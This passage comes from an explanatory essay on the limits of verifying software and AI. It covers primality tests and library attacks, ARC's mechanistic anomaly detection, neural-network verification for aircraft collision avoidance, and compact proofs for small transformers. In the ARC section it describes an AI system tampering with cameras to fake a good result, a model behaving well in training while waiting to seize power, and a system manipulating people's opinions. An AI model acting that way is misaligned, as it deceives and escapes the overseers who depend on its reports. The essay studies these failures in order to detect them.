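Linux already treats some programs this way. It runs certain small programs from users inside its core, but only after a checker has established that they will finish and use only the memory they are allowed to. Rice's theorem guarantees that a checker of behaviour will sometimes be wrong or fail to give an answer, and this one is designed to reject any program it can't verify. That includes some harmless programs, which their authors then have to rewrite. Pérez-Acle describes the general condition for success, which is a checkable list that includes every program the gatekeeper must allow and none that it must refuse. Any other program can be on the list or left off it.

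### Agents in a loop

These replies are strongest for a network that takes one input and gives one output. An agent runs a network repeatedly, and each output can affect the next input. As Melo and colleagues point out, the loop may never end even though each pass does, and a judge that approves each output separately has not judged their combined effect.

An agent with a file system and permission to run code can also run any program a user gives it, within the limits of its memory and time. This weakens the reply about particular programs, because the agent may be one known system but its inputs can be arbitrary programs. If someone asks it to run Pérez-Acle's search through the even numbers and delete a folder when the search succeeds, whether an obedient agent ever deletes the folder depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which a perfect understanding of the agent's network would not settle.

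Ordinary mathematics can be unable to settle what even one fixed program will do. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory. If the axioms are consistent, the machine never stops, but a theorem of Kurt Gödel implies that those axioms can't prove that it never stops. An AI company is unlikely to encounter such a program by accident, though an adversary could construct one.

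Engineers can avoid many of these problems by blocking an action instead of trying to predict it. An agent without permission to delete files can't delete them, whether or not Goldbach's conjecture is true. This works for harms that a guard can detect in a single action. Leaks of a secret are harder to prevent, because each published word may look harmless. Detecting the leak would require knowing what the agent would have published if the secret had been different.

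A time limit also makes every question about the agent's own computation decidable, but finding an exact answer can still take an impractical amount of computation. A program with *m* bits of memory must stop or begin to repeat itself within $2^m$ steps. For 300 bits this is about $10^{90}$ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is right about all programs of a given size must sometimes do work on that scale. Verifying a finite network, which has no loop, can also take a lot of computation, as it did for an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

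Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, consider Rice's theorem hard to apply to real models and argue instead from the amount of computation that prediction requires. They treat a model's response to a forbidden request as a game in which the model repeatedly guesses which tokens belong in the safe response. Earlier work had shown that, under a standard assumption about computation, no fast algorithm can even approximate the smallest number of mistakes that a learner can guarantee in such a game. Spelda and Stritecky infer that developers may be unable to predict how often a model will go wrong, and that attackers face the same difficulty. The inference depends on how well the game describes a language model. Even if it does so well, it is doubtful that this difficulty protects against attackers, because they can keep trying prompts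 without predicting the number of mistakes.

The long running times that Pérez-Acle proves apply to checkers that must always answer and always be right. A checker can be much faster if it may refuse to answer or if it is allowed a small chance of error. Programmers have long accepted such a chance when testing whether a number is prime.

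## Testing for prime numbers: two similar algorithms with different guarantees

A prime number is a whole number above 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself. Much of online security depends on primes with hundreds of digits, and no computer could check one by trying every possible divisor, so programs use quick tests instead. Two of the best known, the Fermat test and the Miller-Rabin test, do almost the same arithmetic, and mathematicians fully understand both. But only Miller-Rabin has a guarantee that holds for every number.

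### A test that is always wrong about 561

The Fermat test relies on a seventeenth-century theorem of Pierre de Fermat. If *n* is prime, then for every whole number *a*,

$$a^n\equiv a \pmod n$$

which means that $a^n$ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *n*. To test *n*, a program picks a number *a*, called the base, and compares the two remainders. With base 2, $2^7$ is 128, which leaves 2 when divided by 7, as it should for a prime. But $2^{15}$ leaves 8 when divided by 15, so 15 can't be prime. For a number with 300 digits, the calculation takes only about a thousand squarings, because the program can replace each result with its remainder before going on.

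Primes always pass, and composite numbers, which are the products of smaller numbers, nearly always fail. Of the more than 11 billion odd composites below 25 billion, only 21,853 pass with base 2. Trying other bases catches most of these, but 2,163 pass with every base. These are called Carmichael numbers, and the smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17.

The number 561 passes because 560 happens to be a multiple of *p* − 1 for each prime factor *p* of 561. These factors are 3, 11 and 17, so *p* − 1 is 2, 10 and 16. By another form of Fermat's theorem, if a prime *p* does not divide *a*, then $a^{p-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. For each of the three primes that does not divide *a*, $a^{560}$ therefore also leaves a remainder of 1, and $a^{561}$ leaves the same remainder as *a*. If one of the primes does divide *a*, both $a^{561}$ and *a* leave a remainder of 0. Since $a^{561}$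 and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by each of the three primes, they also do when divided by their product, 561.

The Fermat test is therefore fully understood and right about nearly every number, but it gives the wrong answer for 561 however many times it is run. Some programs compare $a^{n-1}$ with 1 instead, which shows that 561 is not prime if the base is a multiple of 3, 11 or 17. This rarely helps with a Carmichael number that has three 100-digit prime factors, because a random base is almost never a multiple of one of them.

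### One more check

Gary Miller published the first version of the Miller-Rabin test in 1976, and Michael Rabin added random bases in 1980. The test also uses the fact that if *n* is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 when divided by *n* are 1 and *n* − 1. This is true because $x^2-1$ equals (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1), and a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors.

To test 561, the program halves 560 until it reaches an odd number, 35. It raises the base to the power of 35 and then squares the result repeatedly. With base 2 it gets:

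| Power | Remainder on division by 561 |
|---|---|
| $2^{35}$ | 263 |
| $2^{70}$ | 166 |
| $2^{140}$ | 67 |
| $2^{280}$ | 1 |

The square of 67 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, but 67 is neither 1 nor 560, so 561 can't be prime. We can also find its factors, because 561 divides $67^2-1$, which equals 66 × 68. The prime factors of 561 must therefore be split between 66, which is divisible by 3 and 11, and 68, which is divisible by 17.

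One common way to calculate $2^{561}$ produces these four powers along the way. A Fermat test written that way also computes 67 but does not check it.

Some bases miss the problem. A number passes a round of Miller-Rabin if the first remainder in the list is 1 or if any of them is *n* − 1. With base 50, the first remainder for 561 is 560, so 561 passes. But only ten of the 560 possible bases have this effect, and two of those, 1 and 560, are useless for testing any number. Louis Monier and Rabin proved that for every odd composite number, at most a quarter of the bases mislead. If a program draws *t* bases at random, then

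$$\Pr[\,n\text{ passes all } t \text{ rounds}\,]\le \frac{1}{4^t}\quad\text{for every odd composite } n$$

After 20 rounds, this is less than one in $10^{12}$.

The probability in this guarantee comes entirely from the bases, which the program draws after it receives the number. The rate guarantees for atoms and AI agents depend instead on how often each input occurs. An attacker can read the code and choose the worst composite number, and still have less than a one in $10^{12}$ chance of passing it off as prime. Adding rounds reduces this chance so quickly because a single failed round proves that a number is composite.

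The theorem limits how often a composite number passes. The chance that a number which passed is composite also depends on how many of the tested numbers are prime. About one in 355 odd numbers of 1,024 binary digits is prime, so if someone tests random odd numbers of this size, the chance that one which passes 20 rounds is composite is below one in three billion. But if an attacker submits only composites, any number that passes is composite.

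### When the attacker can predict the bases

The theorem assumes that nobody can predict the bases. Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues (2018), in *Prime and Prejudice*, checked whether this held in software libraries for encryption. Two people who want a shared secret key often use a prime that someone else supplied. If the "prime" is a suitable composite, whoever built it may be able to work out the key. The developers of socat, a data-transfer tool, discovered that its built-in 1,024-bit number was not prime, and could not rule out that someone had planted it.

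GMP, a widely used arithmetic library, started its random number generator in the same state for every test, so the bases depended only on the number being tested, and an attacker could calculate them in advance. Albrecht and colleagues built a 1,024-bit composite that always passed 15 rounds, GMP's recommended minimum, although the library's documentation put the chance of a composite passing that many rounds below one in a billion.

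Other libraries took their bases from a fixed list of small primes. Mathematicians have verified that the twelve primes up to 37 are enough to expose every odd composite below $2^{64}$, or about 18 billion billion, so testing with all twelve guarantees a correct answer in that range without any randomness. For larger numbers, François Arnault had published a method for building a composite that passes with every prime in a given list. Albrecht's team used it to build composites that four libraries always accepted, however many rounds they ran. Picking bases at random from the list made no difference, because the composites passed with every base on it.

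OpenSSL, the most widely used open-source encryption library, chose its bases unpredictably but used too few of them. Miller-Rabin detects a typical random composite much more easily than the worst ones, so OpenSSL ran only two rounds on 2,048-bit numbers and advertised an error rate below one in $2^{80}$. That rate is accurate for random numbers, but OpenSSL needed a guarantee for every input. Albrecht and colleagues constructed composites by multiplying pairs of primes of the form 2*x* + 1 and 4*x* + 1, where *x* is odd. A small example is 91, or 7 × 13, which passes the test with 18 of the 90 bases. For large primes the share is almost exactly a quarter, so the 2,048-bit composites had a one in 16 chance of passing two rounds, the highest the theorem allows.

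Albrecht and colleagues recommended the Baillie-PSW test, which combines one round of Miller-Rabin with a different kind of test. Nobody has found a composite that passes it, which is strong evidence that it is reliable but not a guarantee. There is no proof that such composites don't exist, and Carl Pomerance has argued that there are probably infinitely many. *A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing* (Massimo and Paterson, 2020) presents a test that takes only the number as input, so programmers cannot choose too few rounds. Its chance of error is at most one in $2^{128}$ for every input, the same bound that Monier and Rabin's theorem gives for 64 random rounds.

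The test can also be run without randomness. A refined version of Miller's original test tries every base up to $2(\ln n)^2$, which is about a million bases for a 1,024-bit number. It is always right if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, and Rubinstein notes that Alpöge's proof covers the relevant form of this hypothesis. The test's steps have not changed, but all its outputs are now guaranteed to be correct unconditionally. This makes little practical difference, because 20 random rounds are much faster and the AKS test has provided the same kind of guarantee since 2002.

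### Primes and tampered cameras

Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies AI safety mathematically, uses the Fermat test as a model of how an AI system could fail. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault watched by cameras. A neural network, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show if an AI system carries out a given plan. The system searches for a plan after which the diamond will still appear on camera. The diamond may appear because it is still in the vault or because the plan involves tampering with the cameras.

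ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* compares this kind of situation with testing for primes:

| Testing numbers | Guarding the diamond |
|---|---|
| The number is prime | The diamond is still in the vault |
| The number is a Carmichael number | The cameras show a fake picture |
| It passes the Fermat test | The predictor forecasts a picture of the diamond |
| Someone searches for a number that passes and has an extra property | The AI system searches for a plan that it can carry out and that gives a good forecast |

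Random numbers that pass the Fermat test are nearly always prime, but this may not hold for numbers found by searching for one that passes and also has some other property. If that property is rare among primes and common among composites, the search is likely to find a Carmichael number. For example, no prime above 3 is a multiple of 3, so a search above 3 for a multiple of 3 that passes with every base will find 561 first. Similarly, a search for plans with good forecasts may find one that fakes the picture, if that is easier than stopping a skilled thief. The search itself produces the adversarial input, even if nobody intends it to.

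ARC argues that interpretability would not help if no efficient method could tell the two kinds of plan apart. Researchers could understand every step of the predictor and still not know whether a forecast looked good because of the diamond or because of tampering. Nobody could train the AI system to report tampering honestly either, because training can't teach a network to do something that no efficient algorithm can do. Interpretability could help if an efficient method existed but nobody knew how to train a network to use it.

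Miller-Rabin separates primes from Carmichael numbers, using values that the Fermat test may already have computed, so primality is not an example of this problem. ARC knew of no clear example of two different mechanisms that lead to the same result and that no known efficient method can tell apart. Christiano still gave only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "different mechanisms can always be told apart" is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. Such a law would apply to every possible computation, so failing to find a counterexample is weak evidence for it. A method for telling two mechanisms apart may also exist without anyone finding it. Mathematicians knew the Fermat test long before they had a fast test that dealt with Carmichael numbers.

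The comparison is weakest where it treats tampering like a bare fact about a number. To fake a picture, somebody has to do particular things to particular cameras, and a predictor that can forecast the result probably represents some of those steps. ARC agrees that it would be extremely strange for an AI system to carry out a clever deception without in any sense knowing it. But nobody has a precise definition of what a network knows, so ARC did not want to rely on this intuition.

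Another option is to add cameras and other sensors until tampering with them is harder than guarding the diamond. ARC considers this plausible but frightening as a long-term plan, because the most capable AI systems would in effect be trying to deceive people, and only physical obstacles would stop them.

### Does it look good for the usual reason?

Mechanistic anomaly detection is ARC's proposal for detecting tampering without defining it. Researchers collect cases in which they are confident that the diamond was safe, and look for an explanation, in terms of the network's weights, of why the predictor forecast a picture of it. For each new plan, they check whether the same explanation still applies. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, the picture stays the same, but the light that forms it now bounces off a different object. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs,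 while this method looks for unusual processing, which may happen even when the input looks normal. In principle, a computer could do the comparison even if no person understood the explanation.

A network may make the same forecast for many reasons, and ARC suggested a cautious way of handling them. Suppose that in the trusted cases the diamond appears on camera 97% of the time because nobody tried to steal it, 2.5% because a lock stopped a thief, and 0.5% because of a camera fault. The researchers don't know which reasons are bad, but are confident that bad ones account for less than 1% of the cases. They consider every set of reasons that covers at least 99% of the cases, and raise an alarm if any of these sets fails to explain a new forecast. "Nobody tried" and "the lock worked" together cover 99.5%, so a forecast that depends on a camera fault raises the alarm. A forecast that depends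 on the lock doesn't, because any set without the lock covers at most 97.5% of the cases and so isn't considered.

The same rule raises an alarm if the AI system invents a better defence, since that is also a new reason. ARC suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. Any real defence produces both readings by keeping the diamond in place, whereas a thief has to fake each reading separately. Whether this works depends on how researchers define an explanation, which ARC had not settled.

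ARC also hoped to catch an AI model that behaves well in training only because it is waiting for a chance to seize power. The "usual reason" for such a model's behavior is hard to define, because the model might be acting for the same reason, to gain power, both while it behaves well and when it stops.

Other researchers have tried simpler versions. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested detectors on language models trained to make systematic mistakes in some contexts but not others. The detectors flagged cases where a model's internal activity differed greatly from its activity in trusted cases. Some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked on every model and task, and the researchers concluded that high-stakes uses would probably require better methods.

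*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) proposes a more exact way to compare mechanisms. It uses influence functions, which estimate how a network's result on one input would change if training had put slightly more emphasis on another example. If the network's results on two inputs depend on its weights in similar ways, the method treats them as using the same mechanism. Researchers can calculate this similarity, but that doesn't prove that the result in every case of tampering would depend on the weights differently from the result in every honest case.

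In June 2026 ARC published *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account of its plans. According to this account, nobody has turned the hope behind mechanistic anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". Some people at ARC are still optimistic, but the idea is "mostly on the back burner" while ARC tries to understand why models achieve a low average error.

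The same account describes another obstacle to examining finished networks. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, inspecting them afterwards would be hopeless. ARC plans to address this by watching the network throughout training and recording each new piece of structure as it forms.

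### Primes have a definition

A company could have a language model check each output of an AI system 20 times, but nobody has proved a limit on how likely the model is to miss an unsafe output. If each check had at most a one in four chance of missing any given unsafe output, independently of the other checks, the chance that all 20 would miss it would be below one in $10^{12}$, as with 20 rounds of Miller-Rabin. Without such a limit, some unsafe outputs might pass every time, just as 561 always passes the Fermat test.

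Proving a similar theorem about safety would also require an exact definition of an unsafe output. Monier and Rabin could prove their theorem because "prime" has an exact definition. When the Fermat test accepts 561 as prime, anyone can show the error by multiplying 3, 11 and 17. "Safe" usually has no such definition, and people can disagree about whether a particular answer is harmful even after they have seen all of its effects. In its 2026 account, ARC concedes that no concise set of mathematical rules captures morality well, and describes the question of what an AI system should be aligned to as the most neglected part of its programme.

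The account's preferred approach is an AI system that helps people according to their present wishes and leaves hard questions for them to judge later. The system would then have to improve people's lives without manipulating them into approving of what it had done. This is the same problem as the tampered cameras, except that the system would be tampering with a person's opinion instead of a picture.

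## An aircraft collision-avoidance network: proof without human understanding

Some safety requirements have exact definitions, at least for machines with narrow jobs. For example, a collision-avoidance system should not report that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching fast. Researchers have proved requirements of this kind for neural networks that advise drones how to turn, without working out what any unit in the networks represents.

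The networks come from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored the advice for each situation in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for an onboard computer. They then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in under three megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine possibilities). Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, that aircraft's direction and heading, and the speeds of both. It has six layers of 50 ReLU units and about 13,000 weights. It scores five possible pieces of advice, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

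### One property, infinitely many encounters

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of these networks. One of them requires that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and flying towards the drone. If $f_0$ is the score for "clear of conflict" and $f_1$ to $f_4$ are the scores for the turns, the property is

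$$\min_{1\le i\le 4} f_i(x)<f_0(x)\quad\text{for every } x=(\rho,\theta,\psi,v,w)\text{ in } S$$

where *S* is the set of inputs with

$$1500\le\rho\le1800,\quad |\theta|\le0.06,\quad \psi\ge3.10,\quad v\ge980,\quad w\ge960$$

Here ρ is the distance in feet, and *v* and *w* are the speeds of the drone and the other aircraft in feet per second. The angles θ and ψ are in radians. θ is the direction of the other aircraft, with 0 straight ahead, and ψ is its heading relative to the drone's, so a ψ near π (about 3.14) means the two aircraft are flying in opposite directions.

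Engineers had tested the original system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But *S* contains infinitely many points, and a network could give bad advice at points between the tested ones.

### How a verifier works

A verifier is a program that either finds an input that breaks the property or proves that there is none. It can do this because a ReLU unit has only two modes. It is on when it passes its total through and off when it outputs zero. Once the mode of every unit is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming, a standard method, can quickly check whether any input breaks the property. But 300 units have $2^{300}$ combinations of modes, or about $2\times10^{90}$, which is far too many to check one by one.

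Verifiers avoid most of this work by bounding the range of each unit. If the inputs *x* and *y* both lie between 0 and 1, then *x* − *y* lies between −1 and 1. A unit whose total can't be negative anywhere in the region is always on, so the verifier needs to consider only one mode for it.

These interval bounds are quick to calculate, but they can be loose. Suppose a network computes ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*) for *x* between 0 and 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts the difference between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms as if they could vary separately. A verifier that tracks that both terms equal *x* gets the exact answer, since *x* − *x* is 0.

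In a deep network, any looseness in the bounds on one layer carries into the bounds on the next. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, replaced a more precise method with plain intervals at some steps. This loosened the lower bound on the output by about 6 in a four-layer network and by about 790 in a six-layer one.

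The more careful method bounds each unit by a straight line instead of a fixed number. If a unit's total *z* can lie anywhere between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, then

$$\max(0,z)\le\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

The toy network from the first section shows how much this can help. It computes max(0, *x* − *y*) + max(0, *y* − *x*). Suppose the specification says its output must never exceed 1 when both inputs are between 0 and 1. Interval bounds allow each unit to reach 1, so they limit the output only to 2, which is too loose to prove this. With *z* = *x* − *y*, the straight lines limit the first unit to (1 + *z*)/2 and the second to (1 − *z*)/2. These limits add up to exactly 1, so the output can never exceed 1.

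When even the straight lines are too loose, the verifier picks a unit and considers its two modes separately. In the toy network, if the first unit is on, *x* is larger than *y*, so the second unit must be off and the output is *x* − *y*, which is at most 1. If the first unit is off, the output is *y* − *x*, which is also at most 1, so the verifier doesn't need to split the second unit. In a larger network, it keeps splitting units until it has proved the property in every case or found an input that breaks it. This is called branch and bound. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) shortened the average running time by 17 to 30% by splitting several units at once and skipping the steps in between.

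### What Reluplex proved in 2017

Earlier specialised verifiers could handle only networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, extended a standard method for linear programming. It let a unit's input and output temporarily disagree, then repaired the mismatch, and split the unit only after five repairs. Often, once it had split about a tenth of the units, the bounds fixed the modes of all the others. The results for five of the ten properties were:

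| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft close, straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks checked | 8 hours |
| Aircraft distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Aircraft far enough away: advise "clear of conflict" | Proved for the one network checked | 50 hours |
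| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": repeat it or advise "clear of conflict" | Violated by the one network checked | 11 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | No answer for the one network checked | Timed out |

Reluplex demonstrated the violation by producing an input for which the network's advice disagreed with the original table. This confirmed a fault that engineers had also seen in simulations and planned to fix by retraining.

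Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. This means a proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a fast method that worked for every network would also lead to fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle has many switches, which can be 0 or 1, and a list of conditions such as "at least one of *a*, *b* and *c* is 1". A single ReLU unit can test a condition:

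$$1-\max(0,\,1-(a+b+c))$$

This equals 1 if any of the three switches is 1, and 0 if none is. If a condition requires a switch to be 0, the network uses 1 − *a* in place of *a*. If the network adds the results for *n* conditions, its output can reach *n* only if some setting of the switches satisfies them all. A verifier that always worked quickly could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

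### What verifiers can do now

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and verifiers have become much faster on practical networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the ACAS Xu properties, split into 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three programs answered all of them, including those that Reluplex had left unanswered. They proved the property in 139 cases and found violations in the other 47.

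One of the three, Vibecheck, was written in two months with Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code. It came second overall, and the organisers marked none of its answers as wrong.

Larger networks are harder to verify. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, answered 160 of 200 questions about image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million weights. Each question was whether slight changes to the pixels of one photograph could change its label, so a proof covered only that photograph and its near copies. The program answered 38 of 60 questions that the organisers chose for their difficulty. The competition also included a classifier with 138 million weights, but size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, because some of the questions about that classifier involved changing only a single pixel.

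*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight competing teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 programs and 30 sets. One of those sets used transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to classify images. Its designers kept the networks small because transformers are difficult to verify. The larger one had about 76,000 weights, and GPT-3 had more than two million times as many.

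Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculated bounds for a network with about a billion weights by dividing the work between two graphics processors, but the network had only one hidden layer, so the bounds had little chance to loosen from layer to layer.

A guarantee for every output therefore requires the exact weights, a specification and enough computation, but not a human account of what the network learned. Katz and colleagues describe the structure of large networks as "incomprehensible to humans", and their computer proofs for ACAS Xu don't depend on understanding it. Such understanding can make a proof much shorter, as researchers have shown for small transformers.

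### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most verifiers treat a network's numbers as exact, while the computer that runs it rounds them. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, which some networks use instead of ReLU:

$$\frac{x}{1+|x|}$$

In exact arithmetic, this function never falls as *x* rises. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 when *x* is 15 but about 0.93749994 when *x* is 15.000003. A proof that the output never falls would therefore be mathematically correct but wouldn't hold for the software. Manino and colleagues cite research showing that rounding differences in neural networks are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that verifiers produce. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their checks for accumulated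 error did not guarantee correct results.

An obvious remedy is to verify the actual code, including its rounding. Manino's team tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, from single functions to whole networks. On average, the tools gave the right answer 11% of the time, a wrong answer 3% of the time, and no answer the rest of the time.

Verifiers can also have bugs. At the 2026 competition, the organisers rejected 94 answers from one program and 58 from another because the answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. When a program reports a violation, anyone can check it by running the network on the counterexample, but a report that a property holds is harder to check. The organisers want programs to eventually supply proofs that other software can check, as mathematicians already do with Coq and Lean.

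### Sensors, aircraft and the right property

The proofs also apply to the numbers the network receives, which may be inaccurate. If the other aircraft is 1,800 feet away but the sensor reports 1,900, the input lies outside *S*, and the property no longer constrains the advice.

If engineers know how large sensor errors tend to be, they can seek a guarantee about a rate instead. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, do this for ACAS Xu and a rocket-landing controller. Their method divides the possible inputs into boxes and uses a verifier to find boxes in which every output is safe or every output is unsafe. If the sensor errors follow a known bell curve, it can calculate the probability that the input falls in each box, and

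$$\sum P(\text{safe boxes})\;\le\;P(\text{safe output})\;\le\;1-\sum P(\text{unsafe boxes})$$

Dividing the undecided boxes further narrows the range between the two limits. Unlike an estimate from random tests, this range is certain to contain the true probability if the errors follow the assumed curve.

Good advice also doesn't guarantee a safe flight, because safety depends on how the aircraft respond over time, and every turn changes the network's next input. A separate competition, which Sasaki and others reported on in 2026, covers this problem by verifying a network together with equations for the machine it controls.

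A network can satisfy the property in the formula above in an encounter where its advice comes too late to make much difference. Two aircraft approaching at a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second will cover 1,800 feet in less than a second. In that time, the strongest turn, 3 degrees per second, would move the drone only about 22 feet sideways. Preventing the collision depends on what the network advised several seconds earlier, which this property doesn't cover.

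A property can also be too strict. Another of the ten properties required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks for which it reached a result, but the violations later turned out to be acceptable because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice.

Writing a good property for language is harder still. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns a small network that could help a chatbot recognise when a user asks whether it is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The designers generated many rewordings of a question and drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting lists. Verifiers then tried to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. But a user may word the question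 in a way that falls outside the box, which a proof wouldn't cover.

### Correcting every mistake in advance

For collision avoidance, engineers have a more direct way to get a guarantee, because the original table already gives the advice they want. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) combine a network with a small table of corrections. They run the network on every point in a grid of possible situations and store the correct advice for each point where the network is wrong. In use, the system checks the corrections first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

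In the best designs, the network gave the right advice at no less than 97% of grid points. The combined system was almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table for horizontal turns and more than 10 times smaller for climbs and descents. It fits on existing aircraft computers and matches the original table at every grid point. It would match the table even with a very bad network, but would need more corrections.

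The guarantee applies only to points on the grid, but real aircraft can be anywhere between them. Christensen and colleagues also describe an earlier version of the safety net that covered the space between grid points for one simplified case. Its designers divided the possible situations into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check the network's advice throughout each one. They stored the original advice for every box where they could not confirm that the network's output matched it.

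Both versions are guaranteed to agree with the original table, so they will repeat any bad advice in it. They are also possible only because someone could calculate the right advice for every situation beforehand, and nobody has a table of right answers for a language model.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) hope to obtain similar guarantees for much more powerful systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification according to the model. For a drone, the model would describe how aircraft move and how sensors err, and the specification might require at least 500 feet between aircraft. The proof could cover every case or put a limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues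 expect AI to help build the models and find the proofs.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs are about symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology don't supply complete rules for the real world. In Dickson's view, a proof could at best cover an approximation of what a system does over a short time. The most serious threats, such as engineered diseases, involve processes too complex to model accurately and starting conditions that nobody could measure in enough detail. Dickson also doubts that AI will solve these problems before it becomes dangerous itself.

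AI has since become very good at finding proofs, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude shows, but this does little to answer Dickson's main objection, which is to the model of the world. A better answer is that a proof doesn't always need a forecast. We can prove that the chaotic map never rises above 1 without predicting its path. Similarly, engineers can prove that two aircraft stay apart by considering every manoeuvre within the aircraft's limits on speed and turning, and showing that none leads to a collision. This works when the limits are known and leave enough room to stay safe. For an AI system that talks to millions of people, the model would also have to cover how they might respond, and nobody knows of a comparable limit on what a persuasive message can lead people to do.

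## Small transformers: turning an explanation into a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an explanation of a network can shorten a proof about it. The researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with 8,320 weights, to find the largest number in a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. This task needs no model of the world, and anyone can say what counts as a right answer. The networks were trained on fewer than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible sequences, yet on average they get 99.92% of all sequences right.

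### How the networks find the largest number

A transformer uses a step called attention to decide how much each token in its input should influence the result. In these networks, attention gives each of the four numbers a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The learned score rises by about 1.24 for each step from one number to the next, which multiplies the share by about 3.4. The share of attention that goes to the number $t_i$ is therefore roughly

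$$\frac{3.4^{\,t_i}}{3.4^{\,t_1}+3.4^{\,t_2}+3.4^{\,t_3}+3.4^{\,t_4}}$$

If the input is 12, 50, 47, 3, the 50 receives about 98% of the attention. If 49 replaces the 47, the 50 still receives 77%.

The network then copies what it attends to. Each number raises the score of the matching answer in proportion to its share of attention, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score. Copying is unreliable for numbers from 0 to about 6, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of sequences.

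Gross and colleagues worked this out from one network and then confirmed the main measurements on all 151. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Accuracy stayed at 99.9% when the researchers removed the part of the attention scores that depends on position.

### What makes a proof compact

A compact proof has two parts. One is a program *C* that reads a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument, written once, that for any network of this design the number is never higher than the true accuracy:

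$$C(\text{weights})\le\Pr_{x\sim D}[f(x)=\max(x)]$$

Here *D* makes every sequence equally likely. Running *C* on a particular network completes the proof, and the amount of arithmetic this takes is a measure of the proof's length. A program that always returns 0 would satisfy the inequality but be useless, while one that tries every sequence would return the exact accuracy but take a lot of computation. The explanation helps in designing a program between these extremes. If the explanation is wrong about some network, the program returns a lower but still valid bound for it.

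Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies. These are the main ones, with averages over the 151 networks:

| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat all much smaller numbers alike | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also summarise the attention scores by a few simple patterns | 4 million | 67.5% |
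| The same, with a cheaper limit on what the patterns miss | 2 million | 31.6% |

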